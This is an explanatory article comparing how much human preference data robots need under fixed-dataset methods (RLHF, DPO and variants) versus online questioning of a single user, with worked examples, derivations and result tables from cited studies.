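# How much human preference data robots need: fixed datasets (RLHF, DPO) and online learning from a user

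## What is being compared?

Preference learning teaches a robot how people want a task done. People watch pairs of the robot's attempts and pick the one they like better, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to fit their choices. This is useful when nobody can write down a good score for the task in advance, and when demonstrating the right movement by hand is awkward. The two broad approaches are to tune the robot on a stored collection of these choices, often from many people, or to ask a single user questions while the robot is still learning. It is hard to tell which approach needs less data because they differ in several ways at once.

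Suppose a robot arm can already carry a cup of coffee across a table. Ana wants it to lift the cup well above her laptop and doesn't mind waiting. Ben wants his coffee soon and cares much less about how low the cup travels. Researchers have run similar experiments. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person, and height above the table is one of the things a user may care about. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used preferences alone to change how high and how fast a real arm moved a cube.

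The arm's *policy* is the function that chooses its movements from its camera and joint-sensor readings. A *rollout* is one execution of the policy. A *trajectory* is the states and actions of one whole attempt, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. A *query* consists of showing Ana two trajectories and asking her which is better, and her answer is a *preference label*.

### From answers to scores

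A label records which trajectory Ana preferred, and nothing about why or by how much. To get from labels to something a robot can optimise, most methods assume that her choices follow a hidden score, or reward, *R*, and that she usually (not always) picks the trajectory with the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952, makes this exact:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

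The left side is the probability that she prefers A to B. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 88 per cent when A leads by two.

Suppose trajectory A lifts the cup 20 cm and takes 12 seconds, while B lifts it 10 cm and takes 8. If Ana values the extra 10 cm at 3 points and subtracts half a point for each second, A scores 3 − 2 = 1 point higher than B, and she will choose it about 73 times in 100. If Ben values the extra height at 2 points and subtracts a full point for each second, A scores 2 points lower, and he will choose it about 12 times in 100. The learning algorithm has to infer these weights from the choices. A function fitted to labels this way is a *reward model*. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, which is equivalent to minimising −Σ log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the labels.

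One answer gives the robot little information. Even if Ana never made mistakes, her choice of A would show only that 10 cm of extra height is worth more to her than four seconds. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) describe an error-free answer as a plane that cuts the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. They note that such a choice gives at most one bit of information. To learn Ana's weights more precisely, the robot needs further pairs that trade height against time at other rates.

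The formula is an assumption about how people answer, and researchers have repeatedly modified it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the gap between the options is very large, and the original formula makes such mistakes extremely unlikely. Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's contribution by an attention weight and set that weight to zero for features the person presumably ignored. For example, if Ana was watching only the laptop, her answer is not evidence about her preference on speed.

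A more basic complaint about a single overall score is that it is unclear which trajectory an annotator should call better when one is faster and the other is safer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resulting labels are ambiguous and noisy, and instead asks for a separate label on each quality the annotator cares to name. The complaint is serious for a crowd, but it seems weaker for one user with settled tastes, since her trade-off between height and speed is exactly what the robot needs to learn.

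### Four choices inside "offline" and "online"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to preference labels, then trains the policy by trial and error to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labels themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the algebra that lets the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward model. Researchers also distinguish offline from online methods. For language models, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines RLHF as offline when only a pre-collected set of preferences is available, and online when more can be collected adaptively. In robotics, though, the two words tend to cover four choices that a designer can make separately.

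People may compare stored behaviours or fresh ones. A stored trajectory may come from an old policy, a human demonstration or a random perturbation of a planned path. A fresh one comes from the current policy. If no stored trajectory lifts the cup above 11 cm, Ana can't express a preference for 20 cm.

People may compare behaviours during learning even when those behaviours were recorded beforehand, and this happens more often than the terms "online" and "offline" suggest. Merker and colleagues built a bank of 50,000 simulated trajectories before learning began and drew every query from the part set aside for training. The labels arrived during learning, and each answer shaped the choice of the next query, so the method used offline behaviours with online labels. Asking during training also has drawbacks. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that navigate through crowds, attributes interest in offline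 variants to the burden of continually questioning people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, add that users have to stay in the training loop, and that early exploration may put them or the hardware at risk.

It also matters who gives the labels. If half the people want a high lift and half, just as strongly, want a low one, the single score that best fits their pooled labels won't depend on height, however many labels are collected. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that for robots sold to the public, one shared policy neglects minority tastes, while a policy for each user has few and noisy labels to learn from and multiplies the work of validation. They propose a small number of policies for groups of like-minded users, learned from labels that mark single segments good or bad. How much people differ depends on the task, as even a small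 study shows. With ten users, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) found that driving preferences were very similar, but preferences about how a robot should toss an object fell into four groups.

Finally, the methods differ in what the labels train. The smallest option is a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand. Merker and colleagues' coffee scene has eight features. Four matter (distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table, how upright the cup stays), and four concern irrelevant objects such as an apple. A neural reward model has far more parameters and must also learn which parts of the robot's observations matter. DPO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. The options also differ in how much work remains after this training. Wilde and colleagues assume a motion planner that turns any set of weights into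 a best path, so the robot can move once the weights are known. A neural reward model is usually followed by reinforcement learning, which can take a great many rollouts.

| Approach | Behaviours compared | When people answer | Who answers | What the labels train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as Christiano and colleagues ran it | Fresh | During training | Mostly contractors | Neural reward model, then policy |
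| RLHF on a fixed dataset | Stored | Before training | Usually many people | Neural reward model, then policy |
| DPO in its usual form | Stored | Before training | Usually many people | The policy itself |
| Questioning one user | Stored or newly planned | During learning | One person | Usually a small reward function |

The table gives typical cases, and exceptions are easy to find. Rho and colleagues, for instance, ran DPO as a baseline in simulation and gave it new feedback on the current policy in every round, so DPO was an online method with fresh behaviours there. Offline datasets can also be small. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses stored sets of human answers on simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 pairs in one case and 100 in another.

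Comparing DPO on a big dataset with a robot that asks Ana questions therefore changes all four things. If Ana's robot needs fewer labels, the reason might be that it asked fresh questions, had only one person's preferences to learn, or had only eight numbers to fit. The number of values to fit can matter a great deal. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fitted each of its reward models, for a robot taking shots at eight targets, to 15 answers from one user. Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels for each simulated robot task. Both collected labels during learning, so the difference between online and offline learning can't explain the nearly fiftyfold gap.

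### RLHF began online

The table has two rows for RLHF because the method was in use before it was commonly run on fixed datasets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent 2011 papers on what was then called "preference-based reinforcement learning". The name RLHF came a decade later, with work on language models. Many later papers treat the experiments Christiano and colleagues ran between those dates as the founding work.

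Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a simulator and improved by reinforcement learning on the reward model's current scores. A person compared pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long. The system also refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. The segments came from the policy's latest interactions with its environment, so people kept judging what the robot was doing at that stage of training.

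On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers brought the policy close to the performance of one that had access to the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, with more mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 queries in under an hour. These results are now nine years old and come from simulators, with a single run per task for the human labels. Researchers have since used preference learning on physical arms. Rho and colleagues raised their arm's carrying height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm in three rounds of 50 rollouts.

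Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering the same number of labels all at the start of training, and performance was poor. The reward model had captured only part of the true goal, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced rallies that went on indefinitely. The researchers concluded that feedback generally has to be interleaved with learning. This was a harsh test of stored data, however, because the labels described the behaviour of a policy that had barely learned anything. A dataset of competent behaviour might do much better.

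Language models already behave competently before preference training, and large fixed sets of comparisons became the usual way to train them further. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that plenty of preference data already exists for generative models, and that developers send out material for labelling in batches because questioning human raters interactively is expensive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) suited these conditions because it could train a language model on existing pairs without reinforcement learning. So RLHF is associated with large static datasets because they were convenient for language models, although the method doesn't require them. Even batch labelling can be partly online if each batch contains outputs from the newest model.

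### What "data-efficient" can count

Calling one method more data-efficient than another may mean that the first needs fewer labels, less human time, fewer robot rollouts, or less robot training data before anyone expresses a preference.

Studies usually measure preference data in labels, but they don't all count labels the same way. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, annotators judged each pair of trajectories on several qualities, so 295 pairs produced 1,477 labels. Rho and colleagues report 150 labelled trajectories for the change in carrying height, but instead of comparing them in pairs, they kept the top 20 from each round of 50 by the criterion under test. Each selection implies 600 pairwise preferences (each of the 20 over each of the other 30) but contains at most about 45 bits of information, whereas 600 separate answers could contain up to 600 bits.

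The time people spend comparing depends on what they have to watch. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, so 700 answers would take 35 minutes to an hour. Rho and colleagues' real robot arm initially took 19.8 seconds to finish its task. Watching two such trajectories one after the other at normal speed takes about 40 seconds, so 700 comparisons would take almost eight hours. Short segments save time, but a two-second clip of a moving cup doesn't show how long the delivery takes, which is what Ben cares about.

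Rollouts cost little in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. On a physical arm, every rollout takes real time, and Torne and colleagues consider that the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF needs too many trials to use there. Two methods can also use the same number of labels but different numbers of rollouts. Rho and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels in simulation, but an RLHF-style baseline collected 50 extra trajectories per round for its reinforcement learning, so it needed about twice as many trajectories in total.

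Prior data is the requirement most easily left out of headline figures. Rho and colleagues used 150 labelled trajectories to adjust a large pretrained vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model failed at their task every time until they had trained it on 100 demonstrations. Merker and colleagues' simulated users give 10 demonstrations before the first question, and the robot starts with a list of candidate features.

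Two questions remain for Ana's robot. The first is how few labels it needs to learn to carry the cup as she likes. The second is whether what it learns also works on other tasks, such as lifting a bowl of soup clear of the laptop, or she has to answer everything again. At fifteen answers per task, a hundred tasks would take 1,500 answers. She would give fewer in total with a method that needed 700 answers once and whose result carried over to the other tasks.

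## How does a robot learn from a fixed set of comparisons?

Suppose a company has stored a few thousand pairs of cup-carrying trajectories, each with a preference label, and wants a policy that carries cups the way most people in the dataset preferred. The company has already trained a *reference policy* on demonstrations, so it carries cups competently. RLHF and DPO both start from this policy and are designed to improve it while keeping its behavior close to the original.

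### Fitting a reward, then a policy

RLHF first fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, as described above. It then looks for the policy π that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the trajectories τ that the policy produces. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over those same trajectories. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy more often produces trajectories that are rare under the reference policy. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

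The penalty is there because the labels constrain the reward model only near the stored behaviours. If no stored trajectory lifts the cup above 40 cm, the score at 80 cm is an extrapolation, and a policy trained to maximise the score may well lift the cup that high.

To see what β does, suppose the robot can take only two paths, the high, slow path A or the low, fast path B, and the reference policy takes A 20 per cent of the time. Ana's reward for A is one point higher than her reward for B. The best policy under this objective takes A 29 per cent of the time when β = 2 and 65 per cent of the time when β = 0.5.

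Even when the labels are stored in advance, the robot needs rollouts of the new policy, in simulation or on hardware, because the first term is an average over that policy's trajectories. The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of actions from the stored trajectories alone.

### Removing the reward model

DPO comes from solving that objective on paper. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one average gives

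$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of π\* add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\* itself. It is the reference policy with each trajectory's probability scaled up or down according to its score. (The percentages for Ana came from this formula: with β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4.)

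Solving for the reward instead gives R(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z for a real robot, since it sums over every possible trajectory. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the person chose A:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

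Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β log(π/π_ref) serves as an *implicit reward*. Each training step moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi(A)-\nabla\log\pi(B)\right]$$

which raises the probability of the chosen path relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the margin m is 0, the loss is 0.69, and with β = 0.5 the weight on the update is 0.25. Suppose a few steps bring A from 20 to 40 per cent and B from 80 to 60. The implicit reward of A is then 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and that of B is 0.5 × log 0.75 = −0.14. The margin is now 0.49, the loss has dropped to 0.48, and the weight has dropped to 0.19. If Ana judged this pair many times and chose A 73 per cent of the time, the average loss would be lowest at m = 1, where the policy takes A 65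 per cent of the time. This matches the RLHF answer without using a reward model. With only one stored answer, however, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that, for language models, DPO trains more stably than RLHF and keeps two models in memory instead of four. It also reports that DPO does worse than RLHF on prompts unlike those in its training data and is more sensitive to noisy labels. RLHF's separate reward model can reduce the effect of bad labels, while a policy trained directly on them tends to overfit.

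Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, if a DPO-type loss improves a language model where the reference was poor, it must also make the model worse where the reference was already ideal, because it moves the model away from the reference everywhere. In the cup example, a reference that already took A 73 per cent of the time, matching Ana's answers exactly, would end up taking it 95 per cent of the time. This is a defect if the ideal is to reproduce the spread of people's tastes. It matters less for Ana, who presumably wants the better path every time, and the proof doesn't cover cases where the ideal is to always choose the same option.

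### Why a robot is harder

The derivation treated a trajectory as one choice from a fixed starting point. This suits a language model fairly well, because both answers follow the same prompt and each new word changes the text in a known way. A robot arm acts many times a second, and each action moves the arm and the cup into a new state. The probability of trajectory A is therefore the product of the probabilities of all its actions and of the state changes that followed them. The probabilities of the state changes cancel in the ratio π/π_ref because the physics is the same under both policies, so the log of the ratio is a sum of log-ratios, one per action.

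At 50 actions a second, the 12-second trajectory has 600 terms, and Ana's label applies only to their total. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this dilutes the learning signal at each state in proportion to the trajectory's length. The two trajectories also share only their first state. DPO would ideally compare two actions taken in the same situation, but after the first second the cup is in a different place in each trajectory.

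Luck adds to the problem. Cho, Ju and colleagues point out in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) that a poor policy can occasionally produce a good outcome by chance, and a good policy a bad one. If someone bumps the table during an otherwise careful delivery, the resulting unfavorable label counts against every action the robot took during that delivery.

The usual model's assumption that people judge a segment by its total reward is also doubtful. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where it clearly fails. Suppose the robot is rewarded only when the cup arrives. Two short clips that both end before the delivery each have a total reward of zero, so the model predicts that an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. But if one clip shows the cup moving towards its destination and the other shows it moving away, no sensible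 annotator would be indifferent.

### Judging decisions by regret

Hejna and colleagues fix this with contrastive preference learning. They assume that people compare segments by *regret*, which is how much score the robot's actions gave up compared with acting optimally. V\*(s) is the score the robot can still obtain from state s if it acts optimally, and Q\*(s, a) is the score if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Q\* − V\* is therefore the negative of that action's regret. The method adds these differences over each segment and uses the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the delivery example, moving the cup away from its destination now adds regret, so the two clips no longer tie.

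Conveniently, regret leads straight to a policy. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, a known identity makes Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) equal to α log π\*(a|s), where α sets how much the variety is worth. Substituting it, and leaving out the discount on later steps, gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{t\in A}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\alpha\sum_{t\in B}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)$$

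Training minimises −log P over the stored labels, which is ordinary supervised learning with no reward model and no rollouts. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels this recovers the optimal policy, provided people answer according to regret. This is a strong assumption, because to judge regret Ana needs some idea of what the robot could have done from each state. That is easy enough for carrying a cup but harder for an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

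On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks, the method learned from camera images and matched earlier approaches that used reinforcement learning. It ran 1.6 times as fast and had a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons among the same segments, it beat them on five of six tasks.

Cho and colleagues found a flaw in contrastive preference learning. It scores each stored action as if an optimal policy would take over afterwards, although the trajectory may come from a bad one. For example, a dataset might mix attempts by a clumsy controller and a skilled one. The clumsy controller often spills when it lowers the cup from a height, so people prefer its low paths. The skilled one doesn't spill, and people prefer its high paths. A learner that doesn't know which controller produced each attempt gets contradictory labels and treats the contradiction as random noise.

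Policy-labelled preference learning records the policy behind each segment and replaces Q\* with that policy's own expected score. The score of an action then becomes

$$\alpha\left(\log\pi^*(a|s)-\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{stored}}\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\right)$$

where the second term measures how far the stored policy strays from the optimal one over the rest of the rollout. In practice the algorithm looks ahead a limited number of steps along the stored segment. With a look-ahead of zero it reduces to contrastive preference learning.

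Cho and colleagues compared the methods offline on six Meta-World tasks, using segments of 64 steps. "Dense" sets contained comparisons between all pairs of segments, and "sparse" sets one comparison per segment. The mixed datasets combined rollouts from policies with 20 and 50 per cent success. Averaging their per-task success rates gives:

| Stored data | Imitating the preferred segments | Reward model, then offline RL | Contrastive preference learning | Policy-labelled preference learning |
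|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One source, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

Policy labels do much better than contrastive preference learning, which does worse here than simply copying the preferred segments, though Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier than those in Hejna and colleagues' experiments. The lead over a conventional reward model is less secure. Much of it comes from one task, bin picking, where the policy-labelled method scores 84 per cent on the mixed, sparse data and the reward-model method scores 48 per cent. On the same data, the reward-model method is ahead on three of the six tasks, though only narrowly on two of them. The policy-labelled method has a clearer advantage in size, since it uses about 6 per cent as many parameters.

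A trained critic, rather than a person, computed all of these labels from estimated regret, the quantity both contrastive methods assume people judge by. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithms can learn from such labels, but not whether Ana would give them.

Old datasets often don't record which policy produced a trajectory. Cho and colleagues tried assuming that each stored action was the only one its policy would have taken. This reduced performance slightly on data from a single source and much more on mixed data. The assumption isn't needed when the robot gathers fresh rollouts, because the policy is known. They therefore also ran the method online, from scratch, on five Meta-World tasks. It used about 9 per cent as many parameters as PEBBLE, an online method that has a neural reward model and begins with unsupervised pretraining, and reached similar success rates. They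 found online learning quite sensitive to which queries the system sampled.

### Policies without a readable probability

All the methods so far need π(a|s), the probability that the policy gives to an action. Some robot policies provide it directly. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, writes each movement as a string of tokens, as a language model writes words, so the probability of eight successive actions is a product of 56 token probabilities. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) could therefore apply standard DPO to OpenVLA unchanged. They used no human labels. The preferred actions matched a motion track drawn on the camera image, and the rejected ones came from other examples in the same training batch. After further supervised training, average success on the LIBERO simulation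 benchmark rose by about 3 percentage points. To extend the method to a version of the model with continuous outputs, they still ran DPO on the token version, then used supervised training to transfer the benefits.

Many recent robot policies work differently. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. Countless sequences of steps could lead to the same action, and its exact probability would require adding them all up. Diffusion-DPO, which researchers first developed for image generators, substitutes a quantity that is easy to measure. Training a diffusion policy consists of adding noise to a known action and asking the network to predict that noise. If the tuned network predicts the noise better than the reference network does, the method treats the action as having become more likely. With e for the average squared prediction error,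 the implicit reward is

$$r(a)=\beta T\left[e_{\text{ref}}(a)-e_{\theta}(a)\right]$$

where T is the number of denoising steps. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. As an example, take βT = 10. Suppose tuning cuts the error on the preferred action from 0.30 to 0.26 and raises the error on the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.26. The rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, the margin is 1, and the loss is 0.31.

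*Flow-matching policies* also turn noise into actions, but the network learns a velocity that carries a noisy sample towards the finished action. FlowPRO uses the error in that velocity in the same way. These errors are convenient proxies for probability, but a policy can lower the loss on them without behaving better.

### When the preferred behaviour becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve while both fall, as long as the rejected path's falls faster. This is called *likelihood displacement*, and Wu and colleagues discuss it as "likelihood underdetermination". It couldn't happen in the two-path example, because any probability B lost had to go to A. Suppose instead that the reference takes path A 20 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and other paths 50 per cent. Training could leave A at 10 per cent, B at 1 per cent and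 the rest at 89 per cent. With β = 0.5, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.23, although the robot now takes the path Ana chose half as often as before. The probability that A and B lost has gone to paths that nobody compared, and some of them may go through the laptop.

Wu and colleagues trained a real two-armed robot to pack cosmetic containers into a holder, then fine-tuned it on one round of 40 preference pairs, testing several losses. Plain DPO lowered the success rate to 13 per cent, and to 5 per cent when the containers started in places absent from the original training data. The implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100, though it stayed above that of the rejected actions throughout.

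Their remedy has two parts. The first is a regulariser that adds −½[log σ(r) + log σ(−r)] to the loss for each action in the pair. This term is smallest when the implicit reward r is zero and grows in both directions, so it penalises the policy for moving either action's likelihood far from the reference. The second is a supervised term that trains the policy to reproduce the preferred action.

| Loss after one round of fine-tuning | Success, familiar starts | Success, unfamiliar starts |
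|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and regulariser | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

The supervised term prevents the collapse, but plain DPO with that term still did slightly worse than no preference learning. The comparisons helped only once the regulariser limited how far the rejected action's likelihood could fall. These results come from one task after one round, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

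The full method relies on unusually informative pairs. An operator watches the current policy, stops it when it is about to fail, rewinds the arm to an earlier state, restores the scene and demonstrates a correction. The failed segment and the correction start from the same state, which removes part of the mismatch between trajectories. For later states on the failed path, the algorithm constructs a preferred action by drawing a smooth curve back to the corrected path, so each pair provides many comparisons, each between two actions in the same state.

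Over three rounds, Wu and colleagues collected 100 pairs for packing cosmetics, 161 for capping a pen, 90 for inserting a USB plug and 136 for packing a pencil case. With the stronger of two base models, the final success rates on these tasks were 99, 99, 95 and 93 per cent. Trajectory-level preference optimisation, the form of DPO that GRAPE applies to vision-language-action models, reached 90 to 95 per cent. Imitating only the corrections, with the same schedule for mixing old and new data, reached 87 to 93 per cent, so learning from the failed halves of the pairs as well added about 6 or 7 percentage points.

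The small number of pairs somewhat understates how much human data the method needed, because each pair includes a human demonstration and the base policies had already learned from 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. Wu and colleagues call the method offline because each round trains on stored data, but operators collected new failures of the current policy before every round, so in this report's terms it is online learning in three large batches.

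In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) stay closer to a fixed dataset. They tune a policy that is good at its task but unsafe, using 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, which they sorted by logged costs and not by human judgement. The stored trajectories rarely pass through the same state, so the method compares each recorded action with one sampled from the current policy. It treats the recorded action as the better one if the trajectory is safe and the worse one if it is unsafe. This is often wrong, since the policy's own action may be safe too. In one simulated running task, Verma and colleagues count about 70 per cent of the comparisons as contradictory early in training and 62 per cent later. A supervised term on the safe actions keeps these errors from ruining the policy, and when they removed it, returns collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

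With the term in place, the policy met the safety limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, while the original policy had broken it on all 12. The per-task effects on reward were more mixed than Verma and colleagues suggest when they describe the original performance as largely intact. One simulated walker kept its reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, but in a ball-rolling task the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The average reward over the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65.

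### Keeping the old policy and ranking its actions

If preference tuning might damage a policy, one option is to leave the policy unchanged and use the preferences to choose among the actions it generates. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *DeformPAM*, using a real two-armed robot to sweep a pile of nuts into a T, arrange a rope in a circle and spread out a crumpled T-shirt. They trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations covering 200 to 400 states per task. Then they ran it, recorded eight candidate actions in each new state, and had annotators mark an ideal action and rank the candidates. The preference data covered 200 states for the nuts, 100 for the rope and 146 for the shirt. One state can yield up to 36 pairs (28 among the eight candidates and eight between the ideal action and each candidate), so a small number of states produced thousands of comparisons, though these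 were far from independent.

Diffusion-DPO used these comparisons to tune a copy of the policy, which was then used only to score actions. At each step, the original policy proposes eight actions, the system computes each one's implicit reward by comparing the tuned network's prediction error with the original's, and the robot executes the highest-scoring action. This improved the final result on all three tasks. When the tuned policy also proposed the actions, the robot did worse on the nuts and the rope. On the T-shirt, it did worse than the original policy without preference learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to forgetting during DPO on so little data.

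A separate reward model trained on the same rankings also did worse on the nuts and the rope, though it did well on the T-shirt. This differs from the evidence in language models, where explicit reward models generalise better. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models have enough preference data to train a good reward model, while training on a few hundred robot states leads to overfitting. They also suggest that the implicit reward benefits from what the policy already learned from demonstrations. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments had only 20 trials per method and task.

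Choosing among candidates can't produce an action that the original policy would never generate. If the robot would carry Ana's cup at 10 cm in all eight candidates, it will also do so in the best one. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this limit somewhat by steering a frozen flow policy while it generates an action. The method trains a preference model on human corrections, each paired with the robot's own action from the same starting state. The model's gradient then shifts each action towards what the human would have done. On four precision insertion tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 69 to 90.5 per cent.

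## How does a robot learn by questioning one user?

Ana might answer twenty questions about how the robot brings her coffee, but not two thousand. The classical way to learn from so few answers is to choose a few features and fit only their weights. Here, the cup's height above the table and the delivery time are enough. The robot shows Ana two trajectories, asks which she prefers, updates its beliefs about the weights, and computes which pair would be most useful to show next.

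Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed this approach for robots that move among other vehicles and people. Their algorithm constructs the pairs of trajectories it asks about. In a driving simulator, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't select their questions or didn't construct new trajectories. They then tested it with real people.

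### Beliefs about the weights

The score of a trajectory ξ is R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ), where the φs are the d features and the ws are their weights. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights and applies Bayes' rule after each answer:

$$P(w\mid\text{answer})\propto P(\text{answer}\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives P(answer | w). Suppose the robot thinks a new user is equally likely to weigh height and time as Ana does or as Ben does. It shows the user the two paths from the earlier example, where Ana picks the higher, slower path A 73 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 12 per cent of the time. If the user picks A, the probability that they share Ana's weights rises from 50 per cent to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86 per cent. Picking A again on a similar pair would raise it to 97 per cent. Ben's weights always keep some probability, which is sensible because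 people make mistakes.

A real robot has to consider every combination of weights, and the resulting distribution has no simple formula. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* approximates it with 1,000 sampled sets of weights.

### How far ten answers go

We'll assume for now that Ana never makes a mistake. We can draw her two weights as an arrow, with height on one axis and time on the other. Doubling both weights makes the arrow longer but doesn't change which path she prefers, so the robot needs to learn only the arrow's direction. At first, the arrow could point anywhere in 360 degrees. When Ana prefers a higher path to a lower one that takes just as long, she rules out half the circle. When she then prefers the faster of two equally high paths, 90 degrees are left.

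The robot can now ask about trade-offs. One unit on the axes stands for 10 cm or 4 seconds. The robot asks whether she would wait 4 extra seconds for an extra 10 cm, and she says yes, which halves the range to 45 degrees. It then asks whether she would wait 9.7 seconds for the same 10 cm, and she says no, which halves the range again. Ten questions that each halve the range leave 360/2¹⁰ = 0.35 degrees, about a thousandth of the circle.

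Random questions narrow the range that contains Ana's direction far more slowly. Each one cuts the circle at a random angle, and once the range is narrow, the cut usually misses it. After n random questions, the range averages 360/(n + 1) degrees. That is about 33 degrees after ten questions, and reaching an average of 0.35 degrees takes 1,023. This example favours active query selection about as much as any could, because it has only two features, Ana makes no mistakes, and the robot can choose any trajectories.

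Mistakes slow the robot down. If Ana answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, her answer no longer eliminates half the directions, but only makes them nine times less likely than the other half. The information in a yes-or-no answer with error rate p is

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at p = 0 and about 0.53 bits at p = 0.1. The ten bits above would then take about 19 answers.

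With more features, the robot has more possible weight directions to rule out. The table shows the fewest answers that could narrow the weights to within 10 degrees of the true direction if the robot starts with no knowledge of the user's preferences and every question is ideal.

| Features | Share of all directions within 10° of the true one | Answers needed, no mistakes | Answers needed, 10% wrong |
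|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 18 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 890 | 10 | 19 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.4 million | 21 | 39 |

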